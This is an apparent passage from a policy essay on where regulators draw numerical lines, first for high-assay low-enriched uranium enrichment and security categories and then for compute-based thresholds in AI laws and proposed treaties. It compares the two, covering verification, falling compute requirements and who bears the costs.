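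Both sides argued about a line that *Science* printed in large type in the article, which said that countries with HALEU would be "only days away from a bomb". The society called it inflammatory and unsupported. If HALEU were as usable as HEU, a state with a complete weapons programme and a stock of metal could be days away from a bomb, judging by the IAEA's conversion times. For most countries that might buy a HALEU reactor, the claim is a large exaggeration.

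Both sides cited the same study of advanced reactors, which includes the National Academies' *Nonproliferation Implications and Security Risks* (2023). Kemp and colleagues cited its recommendation for a fresh assessment of HALEU, while the society cited the study against an American redefinition. The study could support both positions because recommending an assessment does not commit anyone to its outcome. It is not wholly independent support for the article, since Lyman sat on the committee that wrote the study.

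### The suspended study

On 2 January 2025 Jill Hruby, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons, seemed to grant the request for a review. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*, Hruby (2025) wrote that the agency was "finalizing plans to commission a National Academies report". She listed reactor type, enrichment, quantity and fuel form as important factors, but did not say whether HALEU was usable in a weapon. She wrote that her agency had regularly evaluated the risks, but that its reports were largely classified.

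Kemp welcomed the announcement and said that the study should cover every type of advanced fuel, which would have addressed the society's best objection. The Trump administration took office less than three weeks after Hruby's letter. It then suspended the study, according to *Trump's "wins" on nuclear power are losses for taxpayers and public safety* (Lyman, 2025), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In May 2025 Lyman called the study's future uncertain, and the National Academies do not appear to have published anything from it since. Hruby had mentioned only plans for the study, so the NNSA may never have formally commissioned it.

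The suspension matters because both sides had deferred to the NNSA. Kemp and colleagues wanted the agency's laboratories to check their estimate, and the society said it would leave discussion of it to the agency. Without the study, outsiders must rely on a public calculation with approximate inputs, because they cannot read the classified reports. Companies are meanwhile settling their reactor designs. Kemp and colleagues had called the review urgent for that reason, since a company has much more to lose if it learns of a lower limit after designing its reactor.

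### Security categories and Lyman's 20 kg

US rules and IAEA recommendations both sort nuclear material into three security categories, which determine how strictly a site must guard it. Category I has the strictest measures, which are meant to prevent theft. Category II measures are meant to detect theft early, and Category III covers smaller or less attractive stocks.

Under American security rules, HALEU enriched to between 10 and 20 percent falls into Category II when a site has at least 10 kg of uranium-235 in that form. Uranium enriched to less than 10 percent never rises above Category III, so the rules have a threshold at 10 percent that the IAEA's table of significant quantities lacks. However, even many tonnes of HALEU never reach Category I.

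In a 2025 paper, Lyman proposes a threshold of about 20 kg of uranium-235 for HALEU. He argues from public data and computer codes that HALEU containing at least that much is comparable in attractiveness to Category I amounts of HEU, uranium-233 and plutonium, and should have similar protection. At 19.75 percent enrichment, about 101 kg of uranium contains 20 kg of uranium-235.

| Threshold | Uranium-235 | What happens at the threshold |
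|---|---|---|
| 1954 export cap, at 20 percent enrichment | about 6 kg | The United States supplies no more to that country |
| American Category II for HALEU | 10 kg | The site must be able to detect theft early |
| Lyman's Category I for HALEU | about 20 kg | The site must be able to prevent theft |
| IAEA significant quantity for LEU | 75 kg | Inspectors should detect the loss within a year |

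Lyman's figure is three times the 1954 cap, and it would only require more guards, whereas the cap stopped deliveries. Lyman's limit would still cover nearly every planned HALEU power reactor. The fuel for the very small reactor in the earlier example contains about three times the proposed amount, and the fuel for the research reactor contains about a quarter of it. The proposal has the same weakness as the *Science* article because it relies on open data that the weapons laboratories have neither confirmed nor corrected in public.

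### The commission's 2026 proposals

American regulators have begun to change how companies must protect HALEU, though less than Lyman wants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed a broad revision of its security rules in June, after President Trump ordered it to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. The revision includes new requirements for Category II material. The commission says these requirements should help companies deploy technology such as HALEU fuel for new reactors.

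The current Category II requirements date from 1979. After the attacks of September 2001, the commission ordered extra security at fuel plants with Category I and Category III material. It issued no similar order for Category II material because only research and test reactors held it in such quantities, and the commission dealt with those reactors individually. A company that wants to make HALEU fuel in bulk would therefore be building under the 1979 requirements, which predate demand for that fuel.

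Under the proposal, a site with a Category II quantity would have to provide "prompt" detection of theft instead of "early" detection. It would also have to store the material in an area with controlled access and delay anyone trying to carry off a large amount. The change from "early" to "prompt" could have a large or very small effect, depending on how the commission interprets it. Requiring delay is a clearer improvement, because a thief would need far more HALEU than HEU and would take longer to remove it. The commission could also add or remove measures at a particular site. Companies that comply with the present rules would not have to change anything.

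HALEU would stay in Category II, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) calls the stronger protection against theft a "bright spot" in a proposal that the group otherwise strongly opposes. Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, is one of the commission's most persistent critics. The group sees the change as an admission that HALEU is more dangerous than regulators had assumed. The commission more cautiously describes it as closing regulatory gaps and matching protection to the attractiveness of the material.

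The improvement would matter most at fuel factories and storage sites. Separate rules apply inside the protected area of a power reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers these rules more stringent, but it wrote them to stop saboteurs from releasing radioactivity, and the same proposal would loosen them. Power reactors would no longer need at least ten armed responders, and some could rely on the local police. An owner could be exempt from most of the reactor rules by showing that no attack could cause a large release, even if guards and operators did not intervene. The small reactors most likely to qualify often need HALEU, and their fresh fuel can be worth stealing even if the reactor is very hard to sabotage. Protecting that fuel would then depend mainly on the rules against theft.

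None of this appears to be in force. The public could comment until 27 July 2026. In late October the commission completed a different rule, which lets companies reuse test data from government reactor projects. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes that rule as the first major change to the commission's reactor regulations completed under the president's order, so the security rule was evidently still pending. Another Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposal, *Modernizing Materials Licensing*, does not amend the regulations on guards and barriers.

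### Ways to redraw the line

Lowering the line to 10 or 12 percent would be the simplest fix to explain. Kemp and colleagues, citing a 2021 report from the Idaho National Laboratory, expect that many designs could go ahead below that level with only modest economic consequences. The effects would be very uneven, however. Natrium and Aurora would both need different fuel and probably substantial redesign, and some of the smallest reactors might not work at all. A limit that applied only to power reactor fuel would not affect research reactors. But if the IAEA moved its own line, it would reclassify as HEU the 19.75 percent fuel that many research reactors adopted in a decades-long effort to stop using HEU.

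A lower line would also mean more work for inspectors. If the IAEA treated uranium above 12 percent as HEU, the standard deadline for detecting the loss of fresh HALEU would fall from a year to a month, and every stock would count as three times as many SQs. A country with five HALEU power stations might need sixty visits a year for their fresh fuel instead of five, and the agency has little money to spare for that. The abrupt change in safeguards treatment would move from 20 percent to 12, and fuel suppliers would presumably start selling uranium at 11.9 percent. Reactors running on less enriched fuel would also make more plutonium, as Alexander Glaser argued in defence of the 20 percent line.

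An extra category between 10 and 20 percent would be less of a burden. The State Department declined to support one for safeguards in 1977, but the security categories show that a middle step is workable. The IAEA could, for example, set a quantity of 50 kg of uranium-235 and a deadline of three months for this range. The five power stations would then need about twenty visits a year. Developers could keep their designs, and would mainly have to accept more inspections and more frequent stocktaking. But someone would have to defend two more numbers, and a compromise number could easily be chosen just because it lies midway between the existing ones, as the 50 kg in this example does.

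Hruby's list of factors points towards case-by-case review, which the commission's proposed power to adjust security at each site would partly allow. Only this approach could properly reflect the differences between fuel forms that the American Nuclear Society emphasised. A company whose fuel is hard to misuse might save a good deal of money. But developers would not know their security costs until late in the design, when changes are expensive, and regulators would need specialists with access to weapons information for every application. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell whether a regulator had been lenient because the fuel was hard to misuse or because the government was in a hurry. The IAEA has to justify treating states differently, so separate arrangements for each reactor could lead to constant disputes.

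The amount of HALEU at each site has changed since the 1950s, and a limit on mass as well as enrichment addresses that change most directly. Lyman's proposal, which includes such a limit, would leave most research reactors unaffected and put the cost on fuel factories and power reactors, which would need Category I protection for their fresh fuel. That could be expensive for a small reactor, because a guard force costs about the same whether the plant produces 5 megawatts or 500. Some owners might respond by choosing fuel below 10 percent, which would be consistent with the *Science* article's argument.

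A limit for each site is much easier to enforce than the national cap of 1954, since the operator knows its own stock and the regulator can check it. It would be less effective against a government that collects fuel from several of its own reactors, so the IAEA would still need a shorter deadline or a middle category for HALEU in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States could adopt the site limit on its own, before it exports many of these reactors, and could revise the 20 kg figure if the suspended study resumes.

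## 2023 to 2026: fixed thresholds for AI and the nuclear comparison

Governments began writing numerical thresholds for artificial intelligence (AI) into their rules in 2023. Their problem resembled the one American officials had faced with reactor fuel in 1954. They wanted to single out AI models that might help cause a catastrophe, but nobody could measure that danger directly. Most based their thresholds on training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model.

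Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until its answers become useful. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A developer could carry out 10^25 of them (a one followed by 25 zeros) by running about 3,200 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months, assuming each chip manages 400 trillion useful operations a second. A model trained with more operations is usually more capable, but the count does not measure what the model can do.

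Developers also set capability thresholds, based on what a model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. They have to test a model to determine whether it has reached one.

### The current figures

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the American government. It set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, much as the IAEA has separate quantities for different materials. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but two states have since written the 10^26 threshold into law.

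| Rule | Threshold | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | The developer reports to the federal government |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Regulators presume systemic risk, which brings extra duties |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | The developer publishes a report on each new model, and large companies publish a safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Large companies publish safety protocols, from January 2027 |

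The European figure comes from the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026. The July 2026 amendments, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the article. The European Commission can also decide that a model below 10^25 poses systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) counts operations used in later fine-tuning and other material changes as well as in the original training run. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York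 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy with capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and tighter release controls. California now requires large developers to publish how they define such thresholds. Its legislators were concerned with models that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by, for example, "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law has no test for when help reaches expert level, so each company has to decide for itself.

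In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguish a third kind of limit, the risk threshold, which is set on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. They consider compute too poor a proxy for risk to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead, but a good initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. The European and American rules mostly use compute as a filter.

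### Who compares AI with nuclear material

Bill Gates compared AI to nuclear technology in 2019, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis have pointed to the IAEA as a model for regulating AI. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield traces the proposal for a similar AI agency to mid-2023, when companies, governments, the Pope and the UN secretary-general took it up. Belfield also answers critics who say governments do not agree enough about AI's risks and that the IAEA failed.

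Girish Sastry and colleagues make the closest technical comparison in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Industry turns ore into uranium and enriches it to a low or high level, just as it turns raw materials into chips and uses them to train a model below or above some level of capability. Both chains depend on an input that is hard to produce and therefore possible to control. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang go further in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), proposing to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium".

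Sastry and colleagues admit that the analogy is inexact, because chips do the processing, while uranium is the material being processed. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge. By the same reasoning, training compute corresponds to separative work, the effort that goes into enrichment, and a model's capabilities correspond to the enriched product. The AI laws therefore set their thresholds by the effort that goes into a model, while the IAEA measures the material that enrichment produces.

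Some proposed treaties would ban training outright above a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify numbers. One sets the threshold at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The highest is a thousand times the lowest, whereas the 1994 dispute over the IAEA's figure for plutonium was about an eightfold difference, between 8 kg and 1 kg.

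The lowest of these limits is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. It would have an international authority monitor training runs above 10^22 operations and ban those above 10^24. It would also place controls on any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips.

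AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the nuclear comparison "conceptually flawed", chiefly because AI is a general-purpose technology. Highly enriched uranium has few civil uses, so a government that restricts it gives up little. A limit on training compute would apply equally to a model for finding drugs and one for attacking computer networks. This is a serious objection to copying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a weaker one to comparing how officials choose a number and what happens to it afterwards.

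Published comparisons of AI and nuclear rules mostly cover institutions and verification. They rarely discuss whose skill a threshold is based on or how much margin it includes, so parallels on those points are inferred from the two sets of rules.

### What inspectors could count

Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome in advance. Researchers can partly work out how a model reaches its answers, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

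Chips, however, are physical objects that inspectors could count, and inspectors could also examine how people use them. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that, with substantial preparation, checking limits on large-scale AI development need not be harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already managed. To estimate the inspection work, Baker assumed a number of chips needed for a violation and a 90 percent chance of detecting one. That number of chips is the closest equivalent in the AI literature to a significant quantity.

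Little of that preparation has happened. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the European and American rules provided no independent technical way to check whether developers report their training compute accurately or disclose every run. An IAEA inspector can weigh a container of plutonium, but AI regulators mostly have to accept the developer's figure.

Even perfect records of compute would miss some ways of acquiring a dangerous model. A thief can copy a trained model and leave the original in place, whereas stolen plutonium shows up as a gap in the operator's accounts. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation that has no equivalent in uranium enrichment. The small model then gains some of the larger one's abilities with much less computation.

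Developers also increasingly improve models after pre-training, the main training run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training computation as its example of a proxy going wrong. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback, has become more important, as has inference, the computation a model uses while answering. California's count includes reinforcement learning, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing threshold imposes duties based on inference. A developer can therefore keep a model under the threshold and have it use more computation on each question.

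### Whose abilities the thresholds assume

The IAEA's reference actor is a government making its first weapon. A compute threshold involves two actors, a company able to train the model and a person who might misuse it. The laws describe the company fairly clearly. In California it is a developer able to train a model using 10^26 operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation.

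The second actor, the person the model helps, matters more for capability thresholds. A model that explains standard laboratory methods might greatly help a novice but be no use to a professional virologist. The phrase "expert-level assistance" describes the quality of the help but not who receives it. Two developers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one tested it with novices and the other with trained biologists. Similarly, the IAEA published its 8 kg significant quantity without describing the country it had in mind.

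California also excludes harm from information that is already public in a substantially similar form. This makes sense for judging how much a model adds to the danger, but the exclusion will cover more of a model's advice as more information becomes public. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, by contrast, cited published weapons knowledge as a reason to tighten the IAEA's quantities, because it made would-be bomb makers more capable.

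A developer with better methods can also get a more capable model from 10^25 operations than a less skilled one can, just as a skilled weapon designer needs less plutonium. A single threshold for all developers is therefore too high for the more skilled ones.

### Margins and the jump at the line

When Biden signed the executive order, no publicly known model had reached its threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold therefore left a margin of time before developers reached it with a later generation of models. The lower European threshold was close to the compute used for the largest models of 2023. Neither figure was calculated from how much compute makes a model dangerous. In that respect they resemble the 20 percent enrichment line, which Lawrence Hafstad chose partly because reactors worked well enough at that enrichment.

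The treaty proposals have a more explicit margin. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would start monitoring at a hundredth of the compute it bans, and two other proposals use the same ratio. This margin makes the rule stricter, whereas the IAEA's allowance for manufacturing losses makes its significant quantities larger and therefore less strict.

The draft's limits on hardware are less cautious than they look. If each H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the banned 10^24 operations. But the draft separately bans further training of existing models above 10^23 operations, which the same chips could reach in six months. A patient developer could therefore break the second ban with a cluster small enough to escape control. This problem is similar to the slow removal of plutonium in amounts below one significant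 quantity.

Baker and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that capability rises smoothly with compute. A model does not change abruptly at 10^25 operations, just as uranium does not at 20 percent. A threshold gives developers a reason to stop just below it, as fuel suppliers do at 19.75 percent. Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, criticised compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* warns that developers might game them, and that models above the line may be no more dangerous than those below it. Cohere had a commercial interest in the question, but experience with uranium supports the warning about gaming.

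The EU has softened the jump by making its line a presumption and letting the Commission designate models below it. The IAEA has no such discretion over how it classes uranium at 19.75 percent. The power to designate models should help with unusual ones if the Commission uses it. If it doesn't, companies and the public may come to regard any model below 10^25 as safe. American regulators warned of a similar problem in 1978, when they said people might regard losses below 8 kg as tolerable.

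### A requirement that keeps falling

Skilled weapon designers can reduce the material they need, but not to nearly nothing, because fission requires a certain amount. Even Cochran and Paine, who proposed the strictest quantities anyone has suggested, set the figure for plutonium at 1 kg. If there is a similar minimum for the compute that a given AI capability needs, nobody knows where it is, and developers have needed less every year.

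Anson Ho and colleagues measured this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by placing models on one scale of estimated capability and looking for later models that matched earlier ones with less training compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives their result as a roughly sixfold reduction each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a twofold to sixfold reduction, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold.

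Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today, the same as California's threshold. The next table shows how that requirement would fall at three of these rates.

| Yearly reduction | After one year | After three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

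At the sixfold rate, a developer who needs 32,000 H100 chips for three months today could do the same work in the same time with about 150 chips three years later. At the sixtyfold rate, a single chip could do it in two weeks. If the plutonium needed for a weapon had fallen sixfold a year from 8 kg, it would have been below 40 grams after three years, and no inspectorate could have kept up with the change.

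The decline may be slower for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the progress it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes, the move from an older type of neural network to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. It suggests that much of the apparent progress over time comes from larger computing budgets, because such changes yield larger gains at larger scales. If so, someone with 150 chips would benefit less than the headline rates imply. A fixed threshold would then stay useful for longer, though probably not for several decades like the IAEA's.

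Everyone agrees that a nuclear explosion is dangerous, but the capabilities of a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2023 did not turn out to be catastrophic. A regulator who kept lowering the threshold to cover those same capabilities would soon be supervising many harmless models. The case for lowering it depends on first identifying a capability dangerous enough to keep covering as it takes fewer operations to reach, and a count of operations cannot identify one.

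### Who pays for a stricter line

The IAEA's spokesman conceded in 1994 that cost was one reason for keeping 8 kg. Legislators writing AI rules have been more open about cost from the start. California's findings include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies.

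Under present laws, developers bear most of the cost, and many of them are rich. That would change if the threshold fell far enough. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming processors have the computing power of 33 H100 chips, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's limit of 16 H100s corresponds to about 50 gaming processors. Enforcing it would mean tracking processors that shops sell to the public.

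Inspection would also take more work. Suppose a country has a million AI chips, and inspectors can tell by examining a chip whether it took part in a banned training run. If the run needed 10,000 chips, examining 230 at random would give the inspectors a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that was used. If it needed only 1,000, they would have to examine about 2,300. At the sixfold rate, the number of chips needed for the same capability falls tenfold in about 15 months, so inspectors would then have to examine ten times as many chips, even if the country bought no more.

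Baker and colleagues point out that a small share of a country's computing could fall within the margin of error of the methods used to verify it. Large reprocessing plants have the same difficulty, but the loss that inspectors look for there stays at 8 kg of plutonium. For AI, the amount of computing worth detecting shrinks while the total grows, so the error would become a problem sooner than it does at those plants.

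### Changing the number

The people who wrote the AI rules expected their numbers to go out of date. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, which it can do by delegated act, without a new law. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training starts that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that the law applies. The department can only advise, so the legislature would still have to vote on a new figure.

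Regulators do not always revise a threshold when they have the power to. The IAEA could have changed its significant quantities without reopening a treaty, but it still uses the values it published in 1980. The European Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025 on updating its threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass 10^25.

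People who call the European threshold outdated can mean that it is too low or that it is too high. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the International AI Safety Report. At that rate, a threshold set at 10^25 in mid-2023 would have had to rise about 280-fold by December 2026, to 2.8 × 10^27, to keep covering only the leading models. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, the threshold would have had to fall about 530-fold, to 1.9 × 10^22, to keep covering everything as capable as a model at the 2023 threshold. The two results differ by a factor of nearly 150,000.

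The IAEA's critics mostly agreed that its quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be lower. For AI, whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The phrases "state of the art" in the European text and "at the frontier" in the Californian one both imply a rising threshold. This keeps regulators' attention on a manageable number of companies building something new. But it would also end supervision of older models as their capabilities became cheap enough for many more people to reproduce, and such models could be dangerous, as California's findings state.

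A fixed schedule of changes would avoid the need for a new political decision each time, but governments would have to agree on a rate. Over three years, a threefold yearly reduction compounds to 27-fold, and a sixtyfold one to 216,000-fold. Regular review looks more practical. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025) recommended set review periods and continuing expert assessment. The IAEA told the Natural Resources Defense Council in 1994 that it had reviewed its values repeatedly, so a duty to review should probably include a duty to publish the reasons for leaving a figure unchanged.

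### The case for a crude line

A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but it can't test a model's capabilities until there is a model to test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports compute thresholds for this reason, calling them a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" that allows governments to act before dangerous capabilities emerge. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which influenced SB 53, likewise describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure.

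A fixed threshold also makes agreement easier. Two rival governments could agree on a number of computing operations and, with enough access, on whether someone had exceeded it. They might never accept each other's estimates of the chance that a model will cause a disaster, and each could adjust its estimate to suit its own companies. The significant quantity was a useful shared measure for Iran and its opponents while inspectors could still verify the uranium.

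This argument is strongest when a threshold only decides who must report or undergo tests. If the figure is somewhat wrong, some companies do unnecessary paperwork and some models escape attention until a capability test or an incident reveals the mistake. The treaty proposals use compute to decide what nobody may train, and Koessler and colleagues say compute is too imprecise for that kind of decision. The treaty drafters could reply that a ban on creating a dangerous model cannot wait for tests of the finished model. That is reasonable if the danger is as great as they believe, but the ban would need frequent tightening as methods improved, and every signatory would have to accept each new figure.

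Belfield notes that the IAEA's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and suggests that an AI agency could expand gradually too. It could start with the largest training runs. These need tens of thousands of chips in a few data centres, which would be much harder to hide than a cluster of sixteen chips.
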